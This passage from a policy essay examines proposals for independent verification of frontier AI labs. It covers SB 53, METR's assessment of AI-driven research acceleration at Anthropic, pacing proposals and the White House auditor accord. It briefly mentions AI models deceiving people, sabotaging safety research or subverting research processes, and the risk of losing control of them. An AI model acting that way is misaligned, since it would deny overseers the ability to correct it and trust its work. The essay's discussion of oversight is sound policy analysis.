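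New York's RAISE Act is very similar, and Ball pointed out that both laws cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its frontier models. Both laws also mention loss of control over them. A lab that automates its research may use its best model for months before releasing it, or never release it, but it still has a duty to assess these risks.

Critics of the two laws complained that the labs write their own rules and that nobody checks whether they follow them. Ball thought letting labs write their own rules was partly a strength, since nobody knows what the best rules are. But it made the lack of checks more serious, because the public has only a lab's word that it is following its own plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had identified the same gap three months earlier. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted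 that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 does address verification of which developers and models it covers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that when a state department recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify this coverage.

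### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Ball illustrated the gap with an example from a week earlier, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Within 24 hours of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53.

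OpenAI told Nolan that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, and had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that the model lacked such autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

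Ball declined to take a side because he was advising an organization writing a report on how SB 53 was working. It bothered him that OpenAI now had a legal duty to follow its framework while people were settling the framework's meaning by arguing about it on the internet.

An outside body with access to the model and the test results could have judged how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone, which would have helped with part of this dispute. It could not have decided what the unclear sentence meant unless a law or contract gave its interpretation some authority. But it might have made OpenAI clarify the sentence before the release, as the Midas Project said the company should have done.

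### Private bodies to check the labs

Ball envisioned private expert bodies overseen by federal agencies. They would mainly verify that the labs do what they publicly claim to do about safety and security. They would publish some findings and report others privately. They could also help industry develop technical standards and write reports for government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. He expected them to use AI for much of the work, which would help keep prices low enough for new companies to afford.

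Ball compared outside checks on AI labs to financial auditing. If Walmart had to publish its accounts but no auditors existed, investors would have little reason to believe the numbers. In reality, private auditors check them against accounting principles that a private nonprofit writes under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Ball estimated, with help from Codex, that audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At that rate, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would pay less than $20 million a year.

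He acknowledged that checks on AI would almost certainly not work exactly like accounting. Accountants share a standard, while each lab writes its own safety framework, so a lab could pass by keeping a weak promise. Auditors also have thousands of potential clients. Ball and Ramakrishnan had counted perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a verifier that offended one of them could lose much of its income. Finally, financial audits are yearly. If labs release a better model every month or two, as in Ball's slow case, a yearly check would come after six to twelve models.

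He credited the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. She and Jack Clark had proposed it for AI in a December 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, when both were at OpenAI. In the version in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy services from one of them.

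The scheme was voluntary in Ball's April 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit participating labs once a year. In return, the labs would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people misusing their models, unless the labs had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations. Ball argued that a government regulator would be slow to adopt AI and would probably lack money. His example was the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. It had outdated computers and too little funding, even though both parties supported its work.

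Hadfield and Clark wanted government to set the goals, and Ball's 2025 paper left the standards to private bodies. His February 2026 proposal would judge labs mainly against their own claims, which is easier to set up but demands less of them. An idea from his September interview with 80,000 Hours could partly make up for this. He said American bank supervisors can raise a "matter requiring attention" to warn a bank about a practice that breaks no rule but could grow into a problem, and he thought AI supervisors might do the same.

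Ball left open how the bodies would come into being. A legislature could create them, or a lab could hire one. An insurer might agree to cover some of a lab's legal liabilities only if the lab passed verification. But insurance works poorly with his earlier proposal, because a lab with legal protection against misuse claims has less reason to insure against them.

He admitted that verification could cost too much for new companies or become a formality. The labs might capture the verifiers, or the two might lobby together for rules that keep competitors out. He also disclosed that he was affiliated with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, and was an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He advised the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance startup, and held a small share in it. The insurance route could therefore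 benefit him financially, though his argument for checking the labs doesn't depend on it.

### Does automated research justify this?

In Part I, Ball said automation was unlikely to arrive as one recognizable event and in an important sense was already happening. That is a good reason to start building institutions now rather than wait for a clear signal. It also makes automated research too vague a threshold for a law. If a law applied once a lab "automates its research", courts would have to decide whether AI-written code was enough or whether the AI also had to choose the experiments. Ball still relied on the spending test to determine which labs would be covered.

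The case for outside verification depends less on automation than the essays suggest. Nobody checked compliance with SB 53, regardless of what the labs used AI for, and Ball had been working on private oversight since 2024. His April 2025 paper listed AI research as just one kind of work that AI might automate. Automation makes verification more urgent because the labs' most consequential work may happen faster, inside the company, and with models that the public has never used.

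Checking whether a lab keeps its promises also does little to reduce the uncertainty that Ball gave as his reason to act. A lab could follow its safety framework perfectly while nobody outside it knew how much AI was speeding up its research. The separate reports to government would address that, so Ball should have given them a larger place in his proposal.

In Part II, Ball argued about "targeted policy action" but asked little of government. He suspected that the time for independent verification would come "over the coming year or two" and said it might not require a new law. He thought it was probably for the better that lawmakers had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because the drafts hadn't settled who would do the audits or who would assess the auditors. He promised more specific ideas soon.

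Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Ball's remedy was far too small. In *AI #157*, from late February, he agreed almost entirely with Ball about what was happening and called his ideas good, but felt that, given the difficulty of the task, they basically amounted to saying nothing could be done. He also criticized the state laws, because a fine of a few million dollars would not deter a lab even if someone proved it had broken its promises. He did see some value in SB 53, since it makes it illegal for a company to break its own policy, and California law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts.

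Mowshowitz thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were much better than the companies next in line, but he called their plans "woefully inadequate". He wrote that more trust in them would be nice but absurdly insufficient unless people could also trust them to stop when something was about to become truly dangerous. Independent verification can provide that trust only if a lab has promised to stop under stated conditions and someone can enforce the promise. Ball took catastrophic misuse seriously but thought AI was unlikely to go rogue, and he could accept an arrangement that begins with honest reporting. Mowshowitz thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and on that view it doesn't help much to confirm that a lab is following an inadequate plan.

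## March to December 2026: new evidence, rival proposals and the first agreed audits

In February, Ball argued that government should act because nobody knew how far automated research would go. By November, outsiders knew somewhat more, because Anthropic had published an estimate of the share of its research led by AI. METR, the nonprofit Ball had cited in 2024 as an example of private oversight, had also spent eleven weeks at the company finding out how much faster the work was going.

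### Measuring automation at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. It published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

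Anthropic's own models rated the work, so an error in how they classify who is leading a task would affect the whole figure. The figure also measures a share of the work rather than a gain in speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if people use the time saved to check its work.

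METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

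Part of the evidence is an index combining scores from many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

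METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One Anthropic researcher, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. This is close to what Ball imagined in February, a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors.

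Two years of progress in one year is also more than in Ball's example, where a lab that doubles its yearly efficiency gain makes a year and a half of progress in a year. The comparison is loose because METR's index reflects everything that improves models, including computing power, but Ball's middle case no longer looks like a bold guess.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could describe where the redactions mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. This problem will probably get worse, because the more a lab's methods speed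 up its research, the more useful they are to competitors and the more reason the lab has to hide the evidence.

Still, the public learned more through METR than Anthropic had disclosed. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its work a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

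In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

These reviews are the year's best evidence for outside checks, but they also show a weakness in Ball's version. A verifier that only asked whether Anthropic's public claims were accurate could have passed the report, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true if the figure is 1.97. METR found the problem because it asked how fast research was actually going.

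Whether progress appeared to be speeding up also depended on access to unreleased models. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues noted in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. That reading became much harder to defend once METR included Anthropic's internal models.

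### Proofs and large ideas

In February, Ball thought models were very poor at coming up with interesting hypotheses. Mathematical results over the following months made that harder to believe. Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

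So models can have large ideas, at least when somebody gives them a precise problem and a reliable way to check the answer. AI researchers often have neither. In an experiment Clark described, researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. The people who wrote the papers graded the model's work as if it were a conference submission. They rejected both attempts, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, the score for a strong rejection. The model handled the engineering, but it committed early to a narrow approach, ignored feedback and struggled to abandon ideas that weren't working.

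Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since released better models. Fist and colleagues report that on one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But Clark says that when Anthropic tried to automate research on overseeing AI systems, a person had to start some of the agents off in promising directions. Ball's claim needs narrowing. Models still seem to be bad at choosing a question and recognizing when an approach has failed, but a lab can get around that weakness by having a few good people make those judgments.

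### Could a law define automated research?

In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed more than a dozen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people. Others track how researchers spend their time, how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process. The paper also proposed tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by giving them more time and better tools for reviewing.

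None of these measures would make a good coverage threshold on its own. A lab that spends $2 billion on researchers and $8 billion on computing power has a capital share of 80%. Doubling its computing budget would raise that share to about 89%, even if AI did no more of the research than before. Researchers' time is hard to record honestly once a legal duty depends on it. A threshold based on subversion incidents would reward labs for not finding any, and Ball and Ramakrishnan objected to capability tests for the same reason.

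Chan and colleagues write that no single metric is enough, and they don't propose such a threshold. They suggest that governments collect several metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. That seems the right use for them. A spending test could decide which labs must report, and those labs could then report the metrics. This would also fill a gap in Ball's February proposal, which included little detail on how government would learn the speed of automated research.

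Computing power is probably the best place to start. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A verifier could check how many chips a lab has, but deciding what they are for takes more judgment. Anthropic said about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, but it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. Another lab could count the same work as safety research and look more careful.

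In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A distinction like this could help decide what a lab must do before it lets AI systems run a training project with little supervision. But it would be a poor way to decide which labs a law covers, because a company could add a human approval step and say that its process was no longer fully automated, even if the person approved everything.

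OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures and said that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems, so a lab could make its models much better at research while keeping its loss constant. The release of o1 in 2024 exposed much the same problem with compute thresholds.

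### Proposals to slow or stop it

By summer, many people inside the labs wanted more than verification. In July, over 1,300 employees of AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google, signed a statement on automated research, warning that capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

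The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Ball's verifiers could tell the public that a lab was moving dangerously fast, but they couldn't remove the lab's competitive reason to continue.

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found some empirical support for the statement's claim that labs are getting close to full automation. Its claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rested more on qualitative arguments, but they thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify preparation. They also worried that if government did nothing, a public backlash could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centers.

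Their version of pacing is conditional. Government would first identify which automated research activities could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A lab that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff into making automated research safer, or into spreading existing AI more widely. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. The plan has 23 recommendations, including legally required transparency about how labs manage the risks of automated research, at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and technology that would let countries check one another's use of AI chips.

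Fist and colleagues, like Ball, prefer measures that would be useful even if the worst predictions are wrong. Unlike him, they also want government to prepare in case those predictions are right. They leave the thresholds, the most difficult part, for later.

Others wanted to use powers the government already had. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who had published an essay called *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* in September, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea after METR's report came out, arguing that lawmakers should see the unredacted version and whatever else the company knew. A subpoena would get around the redactions without requiring a new regulator, but Congress would learn only what the company knew at the time and would have to ask again a few months later.

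In September, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. A ban would apply even if every lab kept its promises, which answers Mowshowitz's complaint about Ball's remedy. But it needs a definition of recursive self-improvement more than any of the other proposals does. By August, AI was helping to build better AI in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, so a broad definition would have covered Anthropic, while one limited to processes without people would not.

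Eryk Salvaggio doubted that recursive self-improvement was a sound enough concept to support such conclusions. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he argued that recent gains come largely from training models on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Code is one of those tasks, so progress in coding doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He compared a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, arguing that copies of the same model would converge on the same ideas unless something outside the loop supplied variety. He also asked what the "self" in self-improvement is, since somebody has to choose the signal that defines improvement.

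METR accepted part of this. Its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and it warned that messier work might not have sped up as much. Salvaggio's feedback argument is stronger against a fully automated lab than against existing labs. Anthropic's researchers still choose research directions, and every experiment produces results that the model didn't write. His doubts matter a great deal for Casar's ban and for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but less for Ball, who argued that even a modest acceleration deserves attention.

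### Ball at OpenAI

Around June 2026, Ball announced that he would join OpenAI to build and lead a team called Strategic Futures. He had been a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he had concluded that he couldn't think clearly from the outside about frontier labs as new centers of political and economic power. His team would look six to twelve months ahead and advise OpenAI's leaders on policy, while a separate group continued to lobby.

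Ball now argued more clearly that existing rules are poorly suited to automated research because labs will increasingly make their most important decisions, including how to use their best models internally, before any public release. A law that takes effect only at release would come too late. He still expected progress to be continuous, but wanted to "measure twice and cut once." He was also interested in having the Federal Trade Commission state publicly that it would not treat narrowly defined cooperation on a slowdown as illegal collusion. That would partly address the competitive pressure that the employees described, although he warned that companies might present anticompetitive moves as safety measures.

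Ball was most worried about government taking control of frontier AI. A recent executive order had set up a voluntary program in which agencies test models for 30 days before release. The program's details were to be classified, and in practice the National Security Agency would run most of it. Ball feared a future in which officials test models the public doesn't know exist, against standards nobody may disclose. He argued that a society works out how to respond to a new technology through the judgments of all its members, and that policy becomes brittle when a small group of officials with little context makes those judgments alone. He also thought a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective."

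This is consistent with his 2024 complaint about labs that might build world-changing systems in secret, but it is in some tension with his February proposal, under which verifiers would report some findings to government privately. He could reasonably answer that private findings are acceptable when the verifiers and their standards are public. But METR's experience suggests that the private findings may contain most of the important evidence.

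Ball now has a much larger conflict of interest than the one he disclosed in February, which came from his ties to verification groups. He works for OpenAI, one of the companies his verifiers would check, and it benefits if people accept his case against government testing. He replies that he has kept the freedom to write publicly in his own voice and has red lines that would make him resign. OpenAI also did not review the interview before its release. Readers can give him some further credit because he preferred private oversight to government audits in 2024, long before OpenAI hired him. But outsiders can't tell from his freedom to publish how much his new position affects what he notices or chooses to write about.

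### The White House accord

On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump on September 29.

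By then, outside evaluation had support well beyond Ball's circle. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had called in September for evaluators to work inside the leading labs, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he supported giving them employee-like access, as Chan and Huamani reported. The accord differs in several ways from both Ball's design and METR's work at Anthropic.

| | Ball's February proposal | METR at Anthropic | White House accord |
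|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Private expert bodies overseen by federal agencies | A nonprofit that the lab invited | Outside auditors that the companies hire |
| Against what standard | Mainly the lab's own public claims | METR's own questions and methods | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027 |
| Required by law? | Left open | No | No |
| Automated research | The reason for the checks | The subject of the assessment | Depends on the standards still to come |

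Under the accord's deadlines, companies are supposed to hire auditors before the minimum standards are published, so at first an auditor may have little to measure a company against except its own promises. Ball criticized SB 1047 in 2024 for requiring compliance with safety standards that did not yet exist. The problem is less serious here because the accord is voluntary and the gap should last only a month. But unless the standards require it, an auditor could examine a company's internal controls thoroughly without asking how much of the company's research is done by AI.

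Independence is also a problem, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. In Ball's design, federal agencies would at least oversee the verifiers. METR took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline requests and redact the report.

Auditors also depend on a company's employees, who know which records to ask for. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" involving sensitive information. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three disputed OpenAI's account and feared that its statements about them had discouraged open disagreement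 on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Whoever is right, employees who read about the case may be less willing to answer auditors' questions without clear rules on what they may share.
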